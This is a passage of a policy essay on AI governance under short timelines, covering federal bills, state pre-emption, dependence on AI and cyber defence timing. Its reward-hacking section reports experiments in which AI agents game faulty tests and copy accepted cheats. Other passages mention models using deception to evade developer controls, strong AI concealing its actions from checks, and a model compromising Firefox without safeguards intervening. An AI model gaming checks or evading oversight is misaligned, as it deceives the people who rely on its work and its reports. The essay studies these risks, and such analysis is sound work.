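The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. It would create private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how the largest developers manage risk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the department would step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a market of verifiers can adapt to new technology better than rules fixed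 in legislation. He is probably right about the details of testing. The bill's weak point is the requirement that the risk be imminent. Officials can recognise an imminent attack, but they may not see an emergency in any one month if AI speeds up AI research gradually.

The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The power would start almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators inside companies are among the delayed measures, the Commerce Secretary could halt models during those 18 months but would lack the people best placed to say when to do so. CAISI could partly fill in for them, since it already tests models under voluntary agreements, but the Atlantic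 Council says it is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Congress could fund and hire evaluators first and leave the liability rules for later.

The Atlantic Council also proposes limits that would make emergency powers easier to undo. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. These limits wouldn't slow the first response by much, and they would have required the government to explain the Fable 5 order while it was still in effect. But "ongoing" harm is a demanding standard, and a government that discovers a model could help someone build a bioweapon should not have to wait until someone tries.

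Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for this kind of mandatory vetting, but recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible. Under an approval requirement, a slow regulator delays the developer's release rather than the public's protection. That is useful if AI advances quickly, but if progress is gradual, hospitals and small firms would wait for tools that turned out to be harmless. Companies that have already won approval would also have a reason to defend a system that keeps out newcomers.

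Requiring approval before release leaves a large gap under short timelines. An AI company can automate its research with a model it never releases, so the rule may never apply to the model that matters most. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No other provision in the three bills addresses short timelines as directly, and it would be unfortunate if it were among those that start in 2028.

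The White House has shown that some measures can start much sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This kind of agreement avoids the wait for legislation, but lasts only as long as the companies and the administration want it to. It would be most useful as a head start on a law, because auditors who begin work in January will have learned a good deal by the time any bill passes.

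### Several regulators and what pre-emption would give up

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU has applied duties to general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's postponement concerns high-risk uses, not these duties. Having several regulators is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's conditional policies.

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan developed into the FRONTIER Act would have pre-empted state law for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's wording could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall as written, because it pre-empted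 so much state law.

Companies have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. The states could impose 50 incompatible reporting systems, and a small state agency is unlikely to have the staff or access to classified information needed to judge a dangerous model. If AI advances gradually, uniform rules might well be worth a three-year pause in state legislation.

At a 3.6-month doubling time, however, three years is ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in task length. States have already finished the slow work of drafting and passing their laws. If Congress cancelled those laws at once and its own duties took 18 months to start, half of the three years would pass with neither state nor federal rules in force. Pre-emption would also prevent states from responding if Congress passed a weak law and then lost interest.

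It could also narrow what the government learns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definition of a critical safety incident with the state definitions. The federal definition was broader in that it did not require actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Those are the incidents officials would most need to hear about if AI were approaching the fast future.

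Opinion in Congress has since shifted, and none of the three bills under consideration in December would pre-empt stronger state laws. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), shows how federal and state rules can coexist without duplicating everything. A company that complies with the federal rules would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule, while states could still go further. The federal rules would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them. This is a sensible protection against permanent overregulation if AI progresses gradually, but nine years is much too long to wait to correct a mistake if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

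Overlap between agencies is most useful for reporting and inspection, where one may notice what another has missed, and much less useful in an emergency. In 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while the Commerce Department had agreed to test Anthropic's models and then forced them offline. The Atlantic Council recommends that Congress pass a law under which CAISI evaluates models, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricts them only on a written finding from CAISI, and the federal cybersecurity agency supplies threat data. States could then keep their own reporting and safety duties, and a developer given 90 minutes to comply with an order would know which agency to obey.

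## Broad adoption of AI and the dependence it creates

AI adoption can be hard to undo, although it looks much easier to undo than an open-weight release because an organisation can cancel its subscription. After two years, the people who used to do the work may have left, and the instructions for doing it by hand may be out of date. Whether broad adoption is a no-regret policy depends largely on whether organisations keep the people and instructions they need to work without AI.

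### Why adoption counts as resilience

People who use AI at work benefit directly and learn what it does badly. The joint statement in Asterisk adds that defenders can work out how to use AI against cyberattacks and other threats. Use also exposes faults that developers missed. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which became erratic in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to continue past a few turns. In 2010, automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock-market crash, and new curbs on trading followed. People learned from both failures, and society could absorb the damage.

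Such lessons apply only while new systems resemble old ones. At the current pace of progress, experience with last year's models may be a poor guide to how this year's models will fail.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main economic case for adoption. In his 2023 testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he argues that a country's capacity to spread inventions through its economy often predicts long-term growth better than its capacity to invent. He illustrates this with machine tools in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany had more advanced science, but American manufacturers used machine tools in many more industries. The Morrill Act had created land-grant universities, many of which trained mechanical engineers,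 while Germany's engineers concentrated on theory and had weaker links to factories.

Ding applied the same distinction to a 2020 index of national innovation. China's average world rank was 13.8 on measures of invention but 47.2 on measures of diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. He therefore recommends community colleges, advisory services that help small businesses adopt AI, and vouchers that let small firms buy expertise from universities.

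This argument is about economic growth over decades. Ding suggested that AI might not affect national productivity until four decades after its breakthroughs, and told the Senate that his testimony had less bearing on military power. If strong AGI arrives in two years, a country that excels at spreading AI through its economy but lags in inventing it might not have time to benefit from its strength.

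Narayanan and Kapoor also call for legal clarity. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online commerce. Small drones spread quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor also want public agencies to use AI, but carefully. People already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are complicated. If agencies offer nothing better, private companies will do this work with less accountability.

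Training, open data and legal clarity are cheap and easy to reverse, and none requires an organisation to hand decisions to a machine. A public agency that uses AI, however, may come to depend on the system.

### What adoption has done so far

American output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is close to the average since the Second World War. Quarterly growth varies much more. The annual rate was 1.4% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) and 3.6% in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A single strong quarter is therefore poor evidence that AI has started to transform the economy.

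American workers receive a shrinking share of what they produce. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour's share of output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline began more than two decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be its only cause. Hourly pay adjusted for inflation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter, so workers as a group weren't yet seeing the gains in their wages.

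Employment has held up overall but fallen for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the same period, as GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) notes. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, shows that employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

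How people use AI also seems to matter for employment. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found that employment trends were related to AI use that automates tasks, but not to use that helps people do them. These are correlations, and higher interest rates from 2022 could have reduced hiring of young people in some of the same industries. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

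Even perfect data of this kind couldn't rule out a sudden change. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that combine people and AI mathematically, and describes two kinds of displacement. In one, each firm gradually reduces its share of human workers as AI improves. In the other, the economy has already separated into firms staffed by people and firms staffed by machines, and further AI progress can eliminate all the human firms at once. If a machine firm's costs fall from twice those of its human competitors to 1% above them, it still wins no customers, and employment data would still look reassuring. If its costs then fall another 2%, it can take the whole market.

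Wages could rise before they collapse. In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), wages grow while people still do the tasks that AI can't, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Contracts, habits and laws would slow both changes in a real economy, but healthy employment in 2026 is still weak evidence that employment will be healthy in 2028.

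### Losing the ability to work without AI

Organisations become unable to work without AI, usually without deciding to, when they stop replacing people who leave and stop practising the old procedure, until nobody remembers how to handle an unusual case. Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition pushes firms this way, because those that keep close human oversight lose business to those that delegate more. Employers and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, sometimes before AI can do the work, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment".

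The fall in employment of young workers fits this account, since a profession that hires no juniors will eventually run out of experts. But that takes a decade or more. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the people who matter most are the experienced staff who can still do the work without AI, and the Stanford data don't show employers cutting them yet.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need protects people even when elections and consumer choice work badly. If AI supplies the labour, the protection weakens in several institutions at once, and companies that profit can spend the money to influence laws and culture. In their view, humanity could permanently lose control of its future without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI abilities.

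This objection to broad adoption applies even if AI advances gradually, the scenario in which advocates of adoption are most confident. Short timelines make the problem worse by compressing it. If the problem unfolds over two years, for example, American voters will elect Congress only once in that time.

Some of the evidence for this argument is weak. Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of American GDP has been stable at around 60% for over a century, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics series has fallen by 11 percentage points since 2000 without anything like a collapse of democracy. The two measures differ, and a much larger fall could still have the effects they fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it is much weaker here because short timelines already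 assume rapid progress.

Dependence on AI needn't lead to powerlessness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lack of any realistic way to restore it. Hospitals depend on electricity, so they keep backup generators and test them. Similarly, an organisation that regularly does some of its work without AI keeps a realistic way to regain influence it loses.

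Having a person work alongside an AI is not enough to keep people in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Those teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. A caseworker who approves 300 AI decisions a day has very little control over them.

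Dependence also reduces the government's options. Anthropic's customers had almost no warning of the Fable 5 shutdown in June. A government that found a dangerous fault in a widely used model would want to be able to order a similarly sudden shutdown. If thousands of hospitals couldn't function without the model, officials would hesitate, and the model would keep running while they debated. Every organisation that keeps a fallback makes a shutdown slightly easier to order.

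### Faults that spread after adoption

Both camps in the joint statement expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, so they agreed that current AI should not control critical systems. Broad adoption creates pressure to give AI that control, because people tend to give more authority to a system that has worked well for a year. It also means that many AI agents work alongside one another and can copy one another's mistakes.

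In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model submitting work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

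Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained any examples.

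Catching the cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and can learn the method even from a rejected one.

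To study larger organisations, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. This comparison is less conclusive than the others because Vaid didn't randomly assign cheating neighbours other than the planted one.

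The same problem could arise in office work that involves no programming. Suppose agents process benefit claims and an automatic check accepts every file with no missing fields. One agent fills an empty field with a plausible guess, the check accepts the file, and other agents read it as an example. Managers would see faster processing and fewer incomplete files.

The experiments have limits that matter for this comparison. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, most experiments started with a planted cheat, and 80% of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A buyer who tests how models behave in teams before choosing one could avoid much of the problem.

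Vaid's results also support the best reply to this worry, that organisations can contain such faults if they look for them. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record had no labels. In another experiment, two warnings reduced it from 61 of 80 to 2. But 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. Starting afresh also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, but the rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes. For agents that had started with an empty record, it was 32%.

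An organisation can use hidden checks, give agents a way to report problems before work is accepted, and replace agents regularly. These measures work against faults that someone can recognise, but they would do much less against a strong AGI that understood the checks and concealed its actions.

### Revenue that speeds up the frontier

Subscriptions also give AI companies money to spend on their next models. The joint statement notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are explicitly trying to automate their own research as fast as possible. Adoption may help them through both current revenue and investors' expectations of future revenue. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that AI investment had passed $1 trillion. Under short timelines, a policy that spreads AI to build resilience could hasten the danger it is meant to protect against.

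The size of this effect depends on how much revenue the policy adds. Suppose strong AGI is 24 months away, research speed rises at most in proportion to spending, and a national adoption programme raises the leading companies' research budgets by 1%. Development would then take at least 24 ÷ 1.01 months, or about 23.8, so the programme would bring strong AGI forward by about a week at most. If the programme raised budgets by 10%, it would bring strong AGI forward by at most a little over two months.

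A single hospital can ignore this effect, but a large government should consider it when designing subsidies for the whole economy, even though investors would fund most frontier research without its help. The government can promote adoption without paying for that research. It can fund training and open data, buy older or smaller models where they are good enough, and make safety testing a condition of its largest contracts. Spending billions also gives it some influence over its suppliers, which it would lose if it bought nothing.

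### A benefits office after two years

A hypothetical benefits office shows what dependence on AI can cost. The office receives 10,000 claims a month and employs 100 caseworkers, who each handle 100 claims and cost $5,000 a month. It adopts an AI system for $50,000 a month that can process almost all the claims.

It could then keep 20 caseworkers and let the manual procedure lapse, or keep 40, have them process some claims without AI every week, and maintain a list of former colleagues willing to return. After two years the AI system becomes permanently unavailable, perhaps because the government has found a serious fault in it. Restoring full staffing takes two months with the fallback and six months without it, because the office then has to recruit and train new people. Each late claim causes $200 of harm.

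| | No fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Savings over two years | $8.4 million | $6.0 million |
| Claims handled each month after withdrawal | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Months until full staffing | 6 | 2 |
| Late claims | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost of late claims | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Savings minus cost of late claims | −$1.2 million | $3.6 million |

Without a fallback, withdrawal wipes out everything the office saved. The fallback costs $2.4 million in forgone savings and avoids $7.2 million of harm, so it is worth having if the chance of a long withdrawal within two years is above one third. Many managers would put the chance lower and decide against the fallback.

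A hospital should decide differently. If each delayed case did $1,000 of harm instead of $200, the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fallback also protects people against faults in the system and lets a government switch off a dangerous model, benefits that the office's accounts leave out.

A shutdown as short as Fable 5's, which lasted 19 days, would cause about 5,100 late claims without the fallback and 3,800 with it, too small a difference to justify 20 extra salaries. For interruptions this short, the office would do better to decide in advance which claims to process first. If 2,000 claims a month come from people with no other income, even the smaller staff could handle those, provided they still know how to process claims and can tell which are urgent.

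The table probably makes the fallback look easier than it would be, because it is based on a withdrawal that affects only one office. A fault in a popular model would affect hundreds of offices on the same day. They would all be trying to hire the same experienced caseworkers, so two months could easily become four.

### Income support and retraining

Broad adoption also calls for helping people who lose work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger safety nets, partly because they would reduce public anxiety about AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the response to gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, including by meeting people's basic needs.

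Income support works well in all three futures because nobody has to predict which jobs AI will take. Total payments stay low if few people lose work and rise automatically if many do, as long as the office that pays the claims can still function.

Its funding may not expand with it. Suppose that a tax on wages pays every unemployed person half the average wage. If the unemployment rate is *u*, the tax rate has to be

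0.5 × *u* / (1 − *u*).

Paying every unemployed person half the average wage would take a tax of about 2% on wages at the current American unemployment rate of 4%, 12.5% at 20% unemployment, and 50% at 50% unemployment. A government preparing for transformative AI within a few years therefore needs a source of revenue that grows when wages don't. *Position* (2026) proposes a token tax on the use of AI, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

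That last concern comes from the experience of states that live on oil revenue and need little from their people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make it worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, but it built its democratic institutions before it found the oil, which supports writing the rules early. A legal right to a payment set by a formula would leave officials less room to reward loyalty than a benefit they could adjust each year.

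Retraining for particular jobs is riskier. If METR's trend holds, the length of tasks AI can handle will increase another 32-fold during an 18-month course that starts now. The course may still be worthwhile if it leads to physical work or to a job where customers want a person. A course in software testing or bookkeeping could be obsolete well before it ends.

Both camps agree that, before strong AGI, people who lose one task to AI can probably move to another. Retraining therefore makes sense in the gradual future and perhaps in much of the uneven one. But strong AGI would, by definition, also be better than people at learning the new task. A government that can't tell which future is coming should favour short courses and general skills, and should never make income support conditional on finishing a course for a job that may disappear.

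### Which uses need limits on autonomy

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Stopgaps are more valuable if timelines are short, though, because a limit that holds for three years could cover the whole transition.

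Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide time, but object when preserving existing institutions becomes a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their objection is a good argument against banning whole categories of use, but a weaker one against limits that depend on how easily people can correct a mistake.

| Use of AI | Gradual future | Fast future | Limit needed |
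|---|---|---|---|
| Training, open data and clear liability rules | Helpful | Harmless but may come too late | None |
| AI advises and a person decides | Helpful | Helpful while people can still judge the advice | Regular practice without AI |
| AI acts alone, and staff can reverse the result | Helpful | Risky if faults spread unnoticed | Hidden checks, a cap on volume and a tested fallback |
| AI acts alone, and nobody can reverse the result | Helpful only after long testing | A serious mistake | A person approves each action |

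One system can fall into more than one row. The benefits office could let AI approve routine claims on its own, because staff can stop a mistaken payment next month. A mistaken refusal could cost someone their home, so a caseworker should decide every refusal. By the same reasoning, a hospital could let its AI book appointments but not change a drug dose.

These limits needn't be permanent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen say in a footnote to the joint statement that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. They add that nobody is close to that level of assurance.

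The joint statement also counts technology companies among the critical systems that current AI shouldn't control. Most adoption policy is about hospitals, schools and small businesses, where removing a limit two years late would only be a nuisance. But the adoption most likely to bring about transformative AI within a few years is happening inside AI companies, where agents already do a growing share of the research. Limits on autonomy matter most there, and adoption policies such as training grants and open-data portals don't affect those limits.

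## Cyber and biological defences and whether they can be ready in time

Defences against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens are the strongest candidates for no-regret policies. A hospital with working backups is better off whether its attacker is a teenager, a criminal gang using an open model or a foreign army. Officials can fund the backups without settling the dispute about timelines, and if no attack ever comes, they lose only the money spent. The doubts are whether such defences will be ready before the attacks come and whether they would do much against strong AGI.

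### How much time defenders get

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues observe that a capability becomes harder to control as more developers learn to build it. They therefore take the capability and its spread as given and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm, which they call societal adaptation. This can mean avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage. To protect a power grid, for example, a state can deter hackers by prosecuting them, engineers can fix the control software, and the grid company can store spare transformers.

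The first company to reach an AI capability usually spends a great deal on it, and the cost of matching it then falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use this time to build defences instead of trying to keep the capability scarce permanently.

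The buffer is roughly the availability lag, but a government that sees the capability coming can start earlier. Its defence will be ready in time if

*defence time ≤ advance notice + availability lag*,

where advance notice runs from the decision to build the defence until the capability first appears. With a lag of 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for hacking, a defence that takes 18 months must start 11.5 months before any closed model has the capability. A defence that takes three months can start 3.5 months afterwards.

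Those 11.5 months are hard to get. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about ninefold in 11.5 months. Officials would have to commit the money when the best models can handle tasks only about a ninth as long as the ones that worry them, and when nobody could show them a working attack.

Defences that miss the deadline are still useful. If the 18-month programme starts on the day the capability appears and covers people at a steady rate, it will be 36% complete when the open model arrives, and it will keep reducing the danger after that. The lag between a capability appearing and others getting it shrinks to nothing for a state that steals a model's weights, or for anyone who gets past a closed model's safeguards. A developer can lengthen the lag by holding back a release, and each month of delay reduces the notice defenders need by a month.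 Nonproliferation and resilience therefore help each other more than supporters of either usually admit.

### Tools that came to favour defenders

Security researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that the balance can favour defenders comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that anyone can download them. Yet these tools became central to defence. Defenders funded most of their development and could run them with deeper access to their own systems than an attacker would have.

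This is good evidence about where the balance may end up, but not about how soon. Barton Miller's team at the University of Wisconsin published the first fuzzing study in 1990, but Google didn't launch OSS-Fuzz, its free service for continuously testing open-source software, until 2016. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. Society could tolerate a 26-year adjustment in the gradual future, but under short timelines the bad early period could last until strong AGI arrives.

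Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI favours attackers for now. An exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives automated attackers a clear signal of success that defenders often lack. Defenders also make changes on live systems, where a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action. He concludes that organisations can't wait for automated defence to protect them (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

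Chismon's argument fits METR's finding that AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable answers, but the argument covers only part of defence. A software maker can check whether a flaw is real as easily as a criminal can. Getting the fix onto everyone's machines is the slow part.

Suppose a defence takes 18 months: six to find the flaws, three to write the fixes and nine to install them. If AI speeds up the first two steps tenfold, the total falls to 9.9 months, still 3.4 months longer than the lag. Speeding up those steps a hundredfold instead would save less than one more month. Public money would therefore do the most good if spent on installation, for example by paying for technicians at small hospitals.

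### Project Glasswing and the Firefox study

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, was the first large attempt to deliberately create a buffer. Mozilla, one of the selected defenders, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Some were in the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes these as notoriously difficult to find with fuzzers, which test software by feeding it random inputs.

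Mozilla's engineers were optimistic about what this meant. An attacker can spend months looking for a single flaw, while a defender has to find all of them. If machines make every flaw easy to find, the attacker loses much of that advantage. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that the model had found nothing an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which would suggest that the supply of flaws is limited.

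Flaws were still turning up in Firefox in November, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed ones and that the company had sent Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of them may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. But if each new generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders need early access to each one, and a one-off programme like Glasswing won't be enough.

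Finding flaws also creates a danger, because attackers can study the fixes. Firefox's code is public, so fixes often appear there before users receive them. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. It compromised all six, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Each attack produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attack took 12.

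A beginner could not have done this from scratch for $1,000, since the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its 27 October release after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance.

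The timing condition here is a matter of days. Firefox now has weekly updates. If a fix becomes public the day after one update, users wait at least six days for the next, so an attacker who needs two days to build an attack from it has at least four left to use it. Mozilla could close most of that gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Most organisations are in a worse position. Anthropic chose Firefox for its own tests on published fixes partly because automatic updates make it close to the best case for defenders. A hospital scanner that is updated only when a technician makes a yearly visit is near the worst case.

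Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and they want the same kind of AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and small businesses. The Firefox results support their view, because early access helped software developers far more directly than it helped the people who use the software.

### The autumn of 2026

For several months after Mythos Preview appeared, defenders seemed to be doing well. By late September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. The "Black October" disclosures followed, including critical flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Lambert expects the number of known flaws to rise for a long time before levelling off. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, says the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented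 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers ran widely available hacking frameworks on cheap open models, or on closed models through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, and thought best practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

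This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary resilience works against AI-assisted criminals. It is less encouraging about how quickly organisations adopt defences, because security agencies have recommended the same basic precautions for many years and plenty of organisations still haven't taken them.

AISI's December result raises the question of how long basic defences will be enough. Its Zero Energy network imitates a company doing sensitive research, with three separate zones and many recommended protections. AISI spent five months building it, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs in AISI's first test. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

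The test was easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the network had no staff responding to alarms, lacked the latest security updates and had one important Windows protection turned off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In tests by the security company Irregular that used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

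A well-run, monitored network may therefore still withstand an attack, but most hospitals and water companies don't have one. For them, slow defences already fail the timing condition. If attackers can download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra between February and May 2027, an 18-month programme that starts in December 2026 would finish 12 to 15 months too late. After the test, the NCSC gave advice that was suitably quick and cheap to follow. It told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

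In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others had similarly warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). They have an interest in selling defences, but the attacks since September make the warning look reasonable.

### A migration that ran out of notice

Encryption is a harder case because the defence takes years to develop. Most internet traffic relies on public-key cryptography, which is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard for computers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them. Post-quantum algorithms use other problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for candidates in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024.

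Switching to post-quantum cryptography takes years even for a willing and expert company like Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and enabled post-quantum encryption for all its customers' sites in 2022. By spring 2026 this protected over 65% of the human traffic it received, but Cloudflare still had to upgrade authentication, which is how computers prove their identity. In April, after advances in quantum computing, it moved its target for finishing the work to 2029. According to Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, a later executive order gives federal contractors until the end of 2030.

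AI then shortened the schedule again. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that advances in AI posed new threats to digital security, though current models posed no immediate threat. Chan (2026) reported in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* that the agency also said adversaries were collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to speed up the migration (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge* that many observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived.

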